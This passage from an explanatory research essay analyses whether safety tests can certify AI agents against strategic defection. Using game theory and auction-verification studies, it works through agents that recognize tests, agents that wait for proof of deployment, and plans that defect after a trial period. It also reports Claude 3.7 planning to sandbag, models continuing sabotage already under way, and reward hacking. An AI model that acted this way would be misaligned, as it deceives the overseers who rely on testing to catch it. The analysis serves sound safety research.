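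### When some tasks reveal that they are real

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to a coding assistant. A company runs 1,000 tests, deploys the assistant only if it never writes vulnerable code in them, and then uses it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned. A misaligned assistant gains 1 for each piece of vulnerable code it writes in deployment and, in the simplest case, gets 0 for writing secure code.

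| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing | Expected defections after passing |
|---|---|---|
| Defects at random in 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 100 |
| Strategic, can't recognize tests | 37% | 10 |
| Strategic, 1% of real tasks prove that they are real | 100% | 100 |
| Strategic, always recognizes tests | 100% | 10,000 |

A perfect record lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000 if the company assumes the first row, but only to 27% if it assumes the second.

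Running more tests doesn't help much in catching the assistant in the second row. It defects about once per 1,001 tasks, and it would defect less often if there were more tests, which keeps its chance of passing near 37%. The result was different in the deceptive alignment game because the agent there disliked behaving well in deployment, which limited how well it would behave. If the agent doesn't mind behaving well, extra tests mainly reduce the harm it does after passing.

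The third row is a case of what Kovařík and colleagues call a "smoking gun", an observation that could occur only in deployment. An assistant that expects to see one can behave well until it does, so no number of tests will catch it. With these payoffs, and if nothing ever reveals that a task is a test, waiting is its best policy whenever more than about one real task in 1,000 contains such proof. Adding tests makes waiting more attractive, because an assistant that defects without proof is then more likely to be caught. If tests are instead easy to recognize and real tasks are not, a task with no signs of being a test is probably real. The assistant may then defect whenever it sees no such signs, and a more realistic test can catch it.

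*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* reaches a more hopeful conclusion about agents that pick up clues about whether they are being tested. Many tests can still screen out almost all misaligned agents, even if the clues are accurate and related from one test to the next. This requires every clue the agent might see in deployment to have at least some fixed, nonzero chance of appearing in each test. The result therefore doesn't cover clues that never appear in tests, which would prove to the agent that it is deployed.

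AI models were already recognizing some tests in 2025. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the written reasoning of Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, after it read that a high score on biology questions would prevent its deployment. It first planned to give some wrong answers, then wrote that the task "seems like a test of ethical behavior" and submitted correct ones. If that reasoning reflects why it changed its plan, its honest answers are weak evidence of what it would have done without suspecting a test.

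*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* notes that for work involving long-term planning, it may not be feasible to build tests that an agent can't distinguish from the real task, or to judge reliably how well it did. The coding assistant forgets each task before the next, so it needs new proof that it is deployed every time it defects, while an agent that remembers its deployment needs proof only once. If one real task in 10,000 contains such proof and the agent handles 100 tasks a day, an agent that remembers and waits for proof would behave well for about 100 days on average, and could then defect in every task that followed.

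## What do small errors and untested histories add up to?

The one-shot deviation principle assumes that the evaluator knows the advantage of every action at every history. With a real agent, the evaluator has only estimates, and only for tested histories. A deviation estimated to bring no gain may in fact bring a small one, which the agent could collect many times over a long plan. There may also be large gains at untested histories.

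### Small gains, repeated

Suppose that no one-shot deviation gains more than ε at any history. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that no plan can then gain more than

> ε/(1 − γ).

They use linear programming, but a shorter argument also works. Let G be the most that any plan can gain over the policy π, starting from any history. Payoffs must be bounded so that G is finite. Taking the best plan's first action and then returning to π gains at most ε. Continuing the plan instead gains at most a further G, but one period later, so that gain is worth at most γG now. Therefore G ≤ ε + γG, which rearranges to the bound G ≤ ε/(1 − γ). If the agent doesn't discount and the deployment lasts T steps, the same argument gives a limit of Tε.

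| γ | Value of honest work | Most a plan can gain if ε = 0.05 | ε needed to limit the total gain to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.0001 |

In every row, the agent can gain at most 5% of the value of honest work, but this does not limit the overseer's loss. An agent that gains 0.05 each time it defects has a reason to defect in every period, however much the overseer loses each time.

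A plan reaches the bound if the same gain is available in every period and taking it never reduces later gains. For example, an agent might earn 1.05 instead of 1 in each period by skipping a safety check that the overseer never looks at. Skipping it once gains 0.05, and skipping it forever gains 5 at γ = 0.99.

Defections that risk shutdown add up to much less. In the honest-work game with a detection probability of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, let D be 50.55, so that a single defection gains 0.05. Defecting until shutdown gains about 0.10, a fiftieth of the bound, because the agent is usually shut down within a few defections. So the evaluator needs the most accurate estimates for deviations that the overseer wouldn't notice.

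Ju and Lan (2024) also give a lower bound on the gain in *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods*. The most the agent can gain from a history is at least the largest one-shot gain there, since a one-shot deviation is itself a plan. It is at most the largest one-shot gain at any history, divided by 1 − γ. Ju and Lan propose using these bounds to certify trained policies, which developers usually judge by comparing them with other algorithms or a human baseline.

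Estimation errors do no harm if every deviation loses by more than the error. At D = 5 and γ = 0.9, one defection loses 0.5, so an error of 0.05 still leaves a clear loss, and the errors don't accumulate. An overseer who improves detection makes this loss larger and therefore easier for the evaluator to establish.

Close cases take many trial runs to settle. Suppose the evaluator uses trial runs to estimate the value of a single defection after just one kind of history. With γ = 0.9, the agent either survives with a future worth 9 or ends up with nothing, so results vary widely between runs. Getting the average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 31,000 runs, compared with about 310 for an error of 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the surviving agent's future is worth 99, and an error of 0.05 takes about 3.8 million runs.

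### Which histories the gain depends on

The ε/(1 − γ) bound still requires a check at every history. To see what happens when some are missing, we need to know where a better plan's gain comes from. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact answer, now known as the *performance difference lemma*. For any two policies π and π′ and any starting history h₀,

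> V(π′, h₀) − V(π, h₀) = E[A(h₀, a₀) + γA(h₁, a₁) + γ²A(h₂, a₂) + …].

The left side is the agent's gain from switching from the old policy π to the new policy π′. On the right, each A is an advantage measured against the old policy, but the new policy produces the histories h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and the actions taken there. E is the average over chance events. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the gain is 1/(1 − γ) times the weighted average of these advantages over the histories that the new policy visits.

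The proof is mostly cancellation. Each advantage is the payoff in that period, plus γ times the old policy's value at the next history, minus its value at the current one. When we add up the discounted advantages, every value of the old policy except the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. This leaves the new policy's total payoff minus V(π, h₀).

The lemma implies the earlier results for discounted, bounded payoffs. If every advantage is zero or less, the sum can't be positive, which is the one-shot deviation principle. If every advantage is at most ε, the sum is at most ε/(1 − γ).

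It also explains a figure from the first honest-work game. At D = 6, γ = 0.9 and a detection probability of 0.5, a single defection gained 0.5 and endless defection gained 0.91. The endless defector gains 0.5 in each period it is still running. The chance that it is still running halves each period, and the discount factor reduces each later gain by a further factor of 0.9, so the total is 0.5 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + …) = 0.91.

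Now take the plan with three preparations and a final act. Against "always honest", each preparation has an advantage of −0.2 and the final act has an advantage of 10, so the plan gains

> −0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.729 × 10 = 6.75.

This matches the earlier direct calculation. The only positive term comes from the final act, which occurs at a history that tests of an honest agent never sample. More of these tests would give a more precise estimate of the −0.2 but no information about the 10.

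Kakade and Langford call this a *measure mismatch*. If the agent's policy changes only slightly, the change in payoff depends on the average advantage at the histories the policy already visits, but if the agent switches to the best plan, the change depends on the average advantage at the histories that plan visits. A policy that no small change improves can therefore still be far from the best.

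### Measuring the mismatch

The two sets of histories may overlap without matching. For each history, we can divide the share of discounted time that a better plan would spend there by the share of the evaluator's checks that take place there. The largest of these ratios is the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, a term from Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. If we call it C, then

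> the plan's gain ≤ C × (average gain from the best action at each checked history)/(1 − γ).

In the preparation example, tests that only follow honest play never reach the later histories, so C is infinite and the bound is useless. Suppose the evaluator instead runs 1% of the checks at each history with one, two or three preparations. The plan spends 9% of its discounted time at the history with one preparation, nine times that history's share of the checks, so C is 9. The checks find a gain only after three preparations, where it is 10, so the average over all checks is 0.1. The bound is then 9 × 0.1/0.1 = 9, somewhat above the true gain of 6.75.

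An evaluator who reported only the average would make the agent look safer than it is. If each of those histories received 0.01% of the checks instead of 1%, the average gain would fall to 0.001, but C would rise to 900 and the bound would still be 9. Ju and Lan make the same criticism of most guarantees for policy gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms. Those guarantees limit a policy's average shortfall, but a small average doesn't ensure a small shortfall everywhere.

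Agarwal and colleagues show how badly a policy's own data can mislead. Their example is a chain of states with four actions in each and a reward only at the far end. A policy that gives the action leading towards the reward a probability above zero but below 1/4 in every state could in principle reach every state. Its *gradient* is the rate at which its payoff would change if we slightly adjusted its action probabilities, and a gradient of zero would mean that no small adjustment helps. With 1,002 states and γ of about 0.999, the gradient of any such policy is below 10⁻¹¹⁹, yet its payoff is at least 125 below that of the best policy, where the reward in any one period is at most 1.

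The policy almost never reaches the end of the chain, so adjusting its actions along the way makes almost no difference. Agarwal and colleagues computed the gradient exactly, so noisy data doesn't explain this result. An evaluator who relied on samples would record zero. In a similar chain of 50 states that Kakade and Langford describe, an agent that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal.

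This limit applies to methods that stay close to what the policy already does. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms designed to explore can solve the chain with a manageable number of samples. Such algorithms seek out states they have rarely visited, whereas an evaluator watching a deployed agent sees only the histories the agent happens to produce. Ju and Lan (2025), in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning*, write that when data arrives in a single stream, exploring states is much less well understood than exploring actions, and measures such as the mismatch coefficient can be arbitrarily large. Learning is easier with a simulator that can start from any state.

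### What a clean test record establishes

Most safety tests record whether the agent misbehaved and don't measure advantages. Suppose an evaluator does 10,000 independent runs and sees no defection. If the true rate of defection per run is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. In general, n clean runs support an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

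| Clean runs | Highest rate consistent with them (95% confidence) | Cases this allows in ten million deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 30 |
| 30 million | 1 in ten million | 1 |

The limit also assumes that the evaluator recognizes every defection. If the evaluator misses half of them, the limit doubles. Each test run also has to last as long as the deployment it represents. Ten thousand one-day runs add up to 27 years of work, but they don't test how an agent behaves after the first day.

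Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small number of test queries to forecast the risk in a much larger set. They estimate the probability that each query produces the unwanted behavior, which may be tiny but still above zero, instead of sampling one answer. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries in the test set to the riskiest query in the larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure for 86% of their misuse forecasts.

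The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues also warn that a small test set may not capture the extreme cases. An agent that would defect only after three preparations has exactly zero probability of defecting at every history that honest play reaches, so there is no trend to extrapolate. The same goes for the coding assistant that waited for proof of deployment before it wrote vulnerable code.

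The 3/n limit therefore applies to the agent's behavior under test conditions. It doesn't show that defection would be unprofitable, either at the histories in the sample or at those outside it.

### Starting tests off the path

An evaluator can test an agent at a history without waiting for the agent to reach it. Kakade and Langford address the mismatch with a *restart distribution*, which lets a learning algorithm begin from states that its current policy would rarely visit. A language model acts on the text in its context, so an evaluator can write a history, present it as the record of what has happened so far, and see what the model does next.

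In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study done at OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations between users and an earlier model, removed everything after a certain user message, and had a new model write the next response. The new model had not written the earlier responses, so it might never have produced these histories itself. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments of GPT-5-series models.

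The method correctly predicted whether a type of misbehavior would become more or less common between models 84% of the time, counting only cases where the true rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. In the categories that allowed a comparison with tests built from deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. Its estimated rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the true rates.

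For GPT-5.4, they also separated the error caused by using another model's histories from the error caused by an imperfect copy of the deployment environment. With a perfect copy, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The largest actual error was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", a kind of reward hacking (getting a good score in a way that developers didn't intend). The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from the imperfect copy.

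Histories borrowed from an old model can work well for testing a new one when both serve similar users. But a sample of ordinary conversations will contain few histories, if any, in which an agent has partly disabled a monitor. Williams and colleagues also regenerated only one response per conversation, so they tested what the model does at a single step, but not what it would gain by deviating there.

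To learn about dangerous histories, the evaluator has to construct them. The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models sabotage research on AI safety in two ways. In one, a model gets a research task and the testers watch for sabotage. In the other, the model receives a record of earlier reasoning and actions that already amount to the start of a sabotage attempt, and the testers see whether it carries on. The results for four Anthropic models, as the Institute reports them, were:

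| Model | Sabotage without prompting | Continued sabotage already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Preview | None | 0% |

An evaluator who saw only the middle column couldn't have told these models apart. In most cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning also didn't match what it told the user. A model can behave well on the path and badly off it, like the agent that works honestly unless three preparations are already in place. How much this matters depends on how often a deployed model would end up off the path, which the tests don't measure. That could happen after an earlier error or when the model takes over another agent's work.

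### When the agent can tell that the history isn't its own

A constructed history is useful only if the agent treats it like a real one. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when someone else's text is presented as their own earlier output. For questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers independent or blockbuster games, they inserted passages that argued against its usual choice. When asked afterwards whether it had written the text, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these passages as foreign, depending on how they were inserted, and never disowned text it had written. With the prompts that worked best, it caught 95% of inserted reasoning.

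In transcripts that began with seriously misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 disowned the earlier turns 88% of the time. This figure is harder to interpret because it is difficult to get a model to produce such a transcript itself, and without genuine ones there is no way to count how often the model disowns turns it did write. The model may have been rejecting the conduct rather than recognizing the forgery.

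When Wang and colleagues told models to continue an altered conversation, without asking about the alteration, almost none mentioned that anything was wrong. The insertion can still affect a model that doesn't mention it. After a false earlier turn about its preferences, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual answer in 28% of cases without identifying the turn as foreign.

If an agent can tell a forged history from a genuine one, the two count as different histories for the one-shot check, and the agent's policy may give a different action after each. An agent that recognizes the forgery also has good reason to think it is being tested. It could abandon every sabotage attempt that an evaluator started for it and finish the ones it started itself. A low rate of continued sabotage is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but a high rate is still a warning.

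More convincing insertions would help. Wang and colleagues found that insertions were harder to detect when they imitated the model's own style. They also found that their testing software had been adding hidden formatting tags to some messages, and that removing the tags changed how often models disowned those messages. They recommend that evaluators who rely on inserted text measure how often the model can spot it.

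### Choosing which histories to construct

Even if the evaluator can forge histories perfectly, it still has to choose which ones to forge. If there are N kinds of history and the evaluator spreads its checks evenly over them, the mismatch coefficient is at most N for any plan the agent might have, so the bound is finite. But with γ = 0.99 and a million kinds of history, guaranteeing that no plan gains more than 0.1 requires an average gain of at most one in a billion per check. A gain of 0.001 at a single kind of history would bring the average to that limit. Averaging therefore saves no work here, because the evaluator still has to find that one kind of history among a million.

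Kakade and Langford suggest using prior knowledge of which states the best policy tends to visit. For an evaluator, those are the histories that a successful defection would have to pass through, such as ones where the agent has obtained a password it shouldn't have, a monitor has gone down, or a first defection has gone unnoticed. If the evaluator could show from the system's design that only 20 kinds of history offer any gain from a one-shot deviation, they could concentrate on those 20. The guarantee would then depend on that argument about the design, because testing those 20 kinds can't rule out a gain from deviating at some other kind.

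## Has anyone certified learned strategies by checking single steps?

In a small enough game, an evaluator can check every history. The closest precedents are studies of auctions that sell several items one after another. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification* (Thoma, Bosshard and Seuken, 2023) checks single steps at every kind of history, but its strategies come from a solver designed for auctions. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) trains neural networks by reinforcement learning, but verifies the results by searching over whole plans. Neither study applies single-step checks to a trained network, though Thoma and colleagues suggest combining their method with reinforcement learning.

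### Single steps in a sequential auction

Suppose three bidders compete for two identical paintings, which an auctioneer sells in two rounds. Each bidder wants one painting and privately knows its value to them, a number between 0 and 1. In each round the highest bidder wins, pays the bid and leaves, and the auctioneer announces the winning bid.

Even this small game has infinitely many histories, because a bid can be any amount. It also can't be solved by starting with the last round, because the best bid in round two depends on what the bidders infer from round one, and that depends on the strategies they used in round one.

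Thoma and colleagues first replace histories with *public belief states*. A state consists of the round, who has won what so far, and what everyone can infer about the other bidders' values. Past announcements affect later payoffs only through these beliefs, so one check covers all histories that lead to the same state.

They also require strategies to be *piecewise constant*, meaning that a bidder makes the same bid for every value within an interval. For example, bidders might bid 0 in the first round if their value is at most 0.5, and 0.5 otherwise. Suppose bidder 1, who wins all ties, gets the first painting. If the price was 0, the other two bidders must both have low values. If it was 0.5, their values could be high or low. With finitely many intervals, there are finitely many bids and so finitely many belief states.

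A bidder could still deviate by bidding 0.25. These strategies never produce that bid, so the definition of equilibrium doesn't specify the beliefs after it. If bidder 1 wins at 0.25, Thoma and colleagues use the same state as after a price of 0, because a rival with a high value would have bid 0.5 and won. The definition would also have let them leave the beliefs unchanged, but that would repeat the mistake of the evaluator who ignored what an agent learns about monitoring when it survives a defection.

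Now the checks can begin. At each state, the *immediate loss* is the most that a bidder could gain by changing the current bid and then returning to the strategy. This is the largest gain from a one-shot deviation. The total loss is the most that the bidder could gain from any plan. The decomposition theorem relates the two:

> total loss at a state ≤ immediate loss there + largest total loss at any state that could come next.

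The argument is much like the one for the ε/(1 − γ) bound. The best plan's current bid gains at most the immediate loss, and the rest of the plan gains at most the total loss at whichever state comes next. But the theorem uses the actual loss in each round instead of a single ε for every round. The evaluator can bound the gain from any plan by working back from the last round and adding up immediate losses along the worst path.

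The theorem takes the largest loss among the next states, so a gain at a rarely visited state counts in full, which it wouldn't in an average over test runs.

A bidder's value can be any number between 0 and 1, so infinitely many possible values remain. Suppose that in the last round a single rival is equally likely to bid 0 or 0.3, and that our bidder wins ties. When its value v is between 0.5 and 1, the bidder's strategy is to bid 0.3, which always wins and earns v − 0.3. A bid of 0 would win half the time and earn 0.5v on average. Switching to 0 therefore gains 0.3 − 0.5v, which falls from 0.05 at v = 0.5 to −0.2 at v = 1, so the largest gain is at one end of the interval.

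This is true in general. For any fixed bids, the expected payoff is the chance of winning times v, minus the expected price, which is a straight line in v. The best achievable payoff at each v is the highest of many such lines, so it forms a curve that bends upward. The gap between that curve and a straight line is largest at an end of the interval, so the evaluator needs to check only the ends. If the largest immediate loss in the first round of our example were 0.02 and no last-round state had a loss above 0.05, no plan for the two rounds could gain more than 0.07.

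### What the auction checks established

Thoma and colleagues first ran their solver on auctions with two to four rounds and known equilibria. The solver's strategies came close to those equilibria. Each auction took between 3 and 176 core-hours (hours of work for one processor core), and the longest run had four rounds and five bidders. To limit the computation, they required bidders with higher values to bid more, which makes the number of possible beliefs grow in proportion to the number of intervals instead of exponentially.

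The main test of the verification was a two-round local-local-global auction with no known solution. One local bidder wants item A, another wants item B, and a global bidder wants both. A local bidder values its item at up to 1, and the global bidder values the pair at up to 2. The solver found that the global bidder should bid cautiously for A if the pair is worth less than about 1.1 to it, because it may win A and then fail to win B. The verification showed that no bidder could gain more than about 0.00015 (ε = 1.47 × 10⁻⁴) by changing strategy.

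That figure is an estimate rather than a proven upper bound, because the theorem assumes exact immediate losses and the program only estimates them. The program starts from the current bid, tries nearby bids, and moves to any that earns a higher average payoff in random simulations. If this search misses the best bid, the program understates the loss. The payoffs in this auction are simple enough that a large error seems unlikely, but a guarantee would require a search that provably finds the best bid.

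### Searching over whole plans

Pieroth and colleagues use general-purpose learning algorithms. Each player is a neural network that adjusts its strategy to earn more while the others do the same. Such learning can cycle without settling, so they check the strategies after training. Besides auctions, they study elimination contests and price competition between a firm that moves first and one that follows.

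Their verifier holds the other players' strategies fixed and divides the remaining player's possible observations and actions into a grid. It simulates every grid action in every round from each of millions of random starting situations. It then works back from the last round to find the best plan on the grid and compares that plan's payoff with the trained network's.

The computation needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With 64 possible actions, each starting situation leads to 4,096 paths after two decisions and up to 16.8 million after four. For a four-round auction, Pieroth and colleagues had to reduce the grid to 16 points, which gives up to 65,536 paths. A two-stage game took about two minutes to verify on one graphics processor, and a similar game with four stages took about five hours.

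The verifier tests for a Nash equilibrium, so it searches for plans that are profitable from the start of the game. In the earlier example with three preparations, it would find the profitable plan when the final act yielded 20 and pass "always honest" when the act yielded only 10.5. A single-step check after three preparations would reject "always honest" in both cases. An evaluator who cares only about plans that are profitable from the start might therefore prefer the whole-plan search, but that search doesn't cover an agent that ends up off-path by accident.

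It also averages over what players know privately, so a large gain for bidders with a rare value barely affects the result, whereas Thoma and colleagues' bound has to hold for every value.

Here are some of the gains that Pieroth and colleagues estimated, for two common learning algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO:

| Game | REINFORCE | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Auction, winner pays own bid, two rounds | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
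| Auction, winner pays own bid, four rounds | −0.0005 | −0.0016 |
| Auction, winner pays second-highest bid, four rounds | 0.0050 | 0.0039 |
| Elimination contest with related valuations | 0.0330 | 0.0167 |
| Price competition with an uncertain shared cost, second firm | −0.0805 | −0.0863 |

A player's best plan can't be worse than its current strategy, so a true loss is never negative. The negative figures mean the trained network did better than every plan on the grid, so the verifier missed plans at least as good as the network's own and could have missed better ones. With grids of this size, a small estimate is good evidence that a strategy is close to equilibrium, but it is not an upper limit on what a player could gain by deviating.

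Pieroth and colleagues prove that the estimate is at least as large as the true gain, but only in the limit, as the grid becomes finer and the number of simulations grows without end. They don't say how fine a grid would be enough for a particular game.

The proof also needs several assumptions. Players must have perfect recall, payoffs must be continuous, and observations and actions must stay within fixed bounds. The other players' strategies must be *Lipschitz continuous*, as must chance events and the signals that tell players what has happened. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that

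> |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y| for all x and y.

A small change in the input changes the output by at most L times as much. The guarantee covers only deterministic alternative plans that are also Lipschitz continuous.

Most auctions break these rules, because raising a bid by a cent can turn a losing bid into a winning one. To see whether this matters in practice, Pieroth and colleagues ran the verifier on a two-round auction with strategies known to be an equilibrium, so the true loss was zero. The estimated loss was much too high with few simulations, but with many it was slightly negative and approached zero as the grid became finer. This supports the method for similar auctions, but not for games where a good plan could be harder to find.

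### The opponent who rewards only √2

Pieroth and colleagues give an example of such a game. A leader picks a number, and a follower sees it and responds. If the number is exactly √2, the follower's response gives the leader a payoff of 1. Otherwise the leader gets −1.

The verifier tries numbers on a grid with a spacing of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 or some smaller fraction. The grid contains only rational numbers, so it never includes √2. However fine the grid, the verifier reports that the leader can get at most −1, when the true maximum is 1. The follower's strategy isn't Lipschitz continuous, because an arbitrarily small change in the leader's number can change the response by 2.

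Continuity at infinity doesn't help here because it limits only how much the far future can matter, and each player in this game moves only once. Even in a game that ends immediately, an evaluator who relies on a grid needs Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much small differences in observations and actions can matter. In a long game, the evaluator may need both.

The problem remains in practice if the follower's response is continuous but very steep. Suppose the leader's payoff peaks at 1 when the number is √2 and falls at a rate of L on either side until it reaches −1. To be sure of getting within 0.1 of the peak, the evaluator needs a grid point no more than 0.1/L away. If the leader can choose any number from 0 to 2, this takes about 10L points. If each action consists of several such numbers, the evaluator has to cover every combination:

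| L | One number | Two numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 4 million | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10²¹ |

Neural networks like those Pieroth and colleagues train are Lipschitz continuous, so they satisfy the assumption. But the assumption doesn't limit L, which can be very large for a network. The layers work in sequence, and each can magnify small differences in its input. If each of five layers can magnify differences tenfold, L can be as high as 100,000.

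The constants also multiply from round to round in Pieroth and colleagues' proof. If each round can magnify a difference tenfold, a small change in the first of four rounds can be 1,000 times larger by the last. With 100 rounds, the factor would be 10⁹⁹. These are worst cases. Many networks respond more smoothly, but an evaluator would have to show that the network in question does.

Software has many sharp jumps like the one at √2. A server that requires a 20-character password gives an agent nothing if one character is wrong. An evaluator who tested a thousand wrong passwords would learn nothing about what the agent could gain with the right one.

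Single-step checks don't solve this problem by themselves. The decomposition theorem is stated in terms of the best of all possible bids, so it would hold even if only one exact bid brought a large gain. But a program that tries a few bids around the current one would almost certainly miss that bid.

There is probably no efficient way to check for equilibrium in every game. If a game is finite and has no private information, a computer can check whether strategies form an equilibrium, and the time this takes grows manageably with the size of the game. In continuous games with private information, the problem is NP-hard even if the evaluator accepts a fixed error, a result that Pieroth and colleagues credit to Cai and Papadimitriou (2014). NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as games grow, so it doesn't rule out checking small games or ones with a convenient structure.

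### Verification since 2025

*Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025) applies the grid verifier to price competition among three firms over four rounds. A firm that charges less than the average gains customers for later rounds, and a firm that loses too many must leave the market. In one case, a trained firm with a unit cost of 0.51 faced two rivals with unit costs of 0.8. It first priced close to its own cost and drove one rival out by the third round. Then it and the remaining rival raised their prices.

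Like the plan with three preparations, this one gives up early earnings for later ones, and reinforcement learning found it without anyone designing it. Using 32 grid points, the verifier estimated that no firm in any training run could gain more than 0.032 by deviating. When the first firm had a clear cost advantage, its possible gain was at most about 5% of what it could earn. The earlier cautions apply, since a rival's exit makes payoffs jump. The size of the game tree still limited the study to four rounds.

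*Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (2026) tests 150 sets of learned bidding strategies. All of them passed a test that allowed only a small gain from deviating, and 141 also matched the strategies that theory predicts. But this comparison covered only observations that could occur under the predicted strategies. The study notes that its checks don't show the bidders would act optimally after every possible observation, which a complete set of single-step checks would have to establish.

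Another problem arises if the evaluator has only an approximate model of the other players. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) studies agents that learn to play a game by imitating experts, and gives upper bounds on how much a player could gain by deviating from the imitated strategies. These bounds depend on how much a player's best response can change when the other players' strategies change slightly. If the best response can change without restriction, the paper can guarantee only a trivial bound.

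In the honest-work game, a small error in the evaluator's model of the overseer can abruptly change the agent's best policy. With γ = 0.9, the threshold for D is 5.5 if the detection probability is 0.5, but 5.41 if it is 0.49. At D = 5.45, this difference changes the best policy from "always honest" to "always defect".

### From bidders to language model agents

The auctions have several features that make verification possible, and a language model agent at work for months has few of them:

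| | Auction studies | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Follow from known rules | Unknown |
| Decisions | Up to four rounds | Often hundreds or thousands |
| Actions | One or two numbers | Text, code and commands |
| Beliefs | Calculated from the rules and strategies | Hidden, and possibly inconsistent |
| Other players | Available for unlimited simulation | People and systems that may react unexpectedly |

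The most basic difference is that the evaluator knows the payoffs in an auction but not those of the agent. A bidder with a value of 0.8 who pays 0.3 earns 0.5. Without a figure like that for the agent, the evaluator can't compute a loss, even with a faster computer. The evaluator could run the checks for many possible payoffs, as we did with D and γ, but the results would then depend on whether the true payoffs were among them.

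There are also far too many possible actions to check on a grid. A model that chooses from 100,000 tokens at each point can produce 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but an evaluator who skips those needs some other reason to believe that none of them brings a large gain.

Beliefs cause a less obvious problem, because an evaluator may not know what an agent concludes when an alarm fails to go off, or whether it draws the same conclusion every time. Thoma and colleagues, by contrast, know the strategies and the rules, so they can calculate what a bidder should infer from each winning bid.

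The evaluator could shrink the game by grouping actions and histories. With three kinds of action (honest work, preparation and defection) and 20 kinds of history, the policy's action has two alternatives in each kind of history. If the date doesn't matter, checking them all takes 40 comparisons.

Most of the saving in computation comes from grouping histories. Once the evaluator has reduced the game to 20 kinds of history, searching for the best whole plan is easy too. It is harder to show that a result for the small game also holds for the real one. Thoma and colleagues can do this because past announcements matter only through their effect on beliefs, and because payoffs are linear in each bidder's value. Pieroth and colleagues point out that, in general, the solution to a simplified game isn't guaranteed to be close to an equilibrium of the original.

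For a language model agent, a group such as "no alarm so far" could contain one history in which the agent has just read an administrator's password and another in which it hasn't. The same action could gain the agent nothing in one history and a great deal in the other. To rely on the 40 comparisons, the evaluator would have to show that no group contains such a pair.

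## Does a passed check predict how the agent will behave?

Even if an evaluator overcomes these obstacles and finds that no one-shot deviation at any history would raise the agent's payoff, the agent may still misbehave. The result shows that the tested policy is best for the agent, given its payoffs and the overseer's policy. But that policy may itself include a defection, the evaluator may have used the wrong payoffs, or the agent may not follow the policy that is best for it.

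### Policies that already contain the defection

In one version of the honest-work game, γ = 0.9, D = 5, and the overseer detects half of all defections for the first six months but only one in ten from month seven. As before, a missed defection leaves no trace, so only the date matters.

The policy "work honestly for six months, then defect every month until shutdown" passes the check in every month, so it is the agent's best policy. From month seven it is worth 5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 26.3, and inserting one honest month would lower that to 24.7. In month one it is worth 18.7, and defecting immediately would lower that to 13.8. An evaluator who correctly predicted the agent's policy, tested it and reported a pass would have certified an agent that was going to defect.

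The policy to test is "always honest". It passes in the first six months, when defecting once would lose the agent 0.5, but fails from month seven, when a single defection is worth 13.1 and honesty is worth 10. An agent that plans to defect later would lose about 4.8 by defecting in month one, because an early shutdown would deprive it of the profitable months ahead. It therefore has a stronger reason to behave well during the trial period than an agent that will always be honest.

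*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of betrayal, defining trust as reduced monitoring. A trusting player checks every move until its partner has cooperated often enough, then checks each round only with probability p. If it catches a defection, it goes back to checking every round and copying the partner's last move. The model also includes a strategy designed to exploit this player by cooperating until it is trusted and then always defecting.

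Mutual cooperation pays 1 per round, mutual defection pays 0, and defecting against a cooperator pays T. If it takes θ rounds to win trust, n rounds remain after that, and monitoring costs ε per round, the exploiter earns

> θ(1 − ε) + T × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p.

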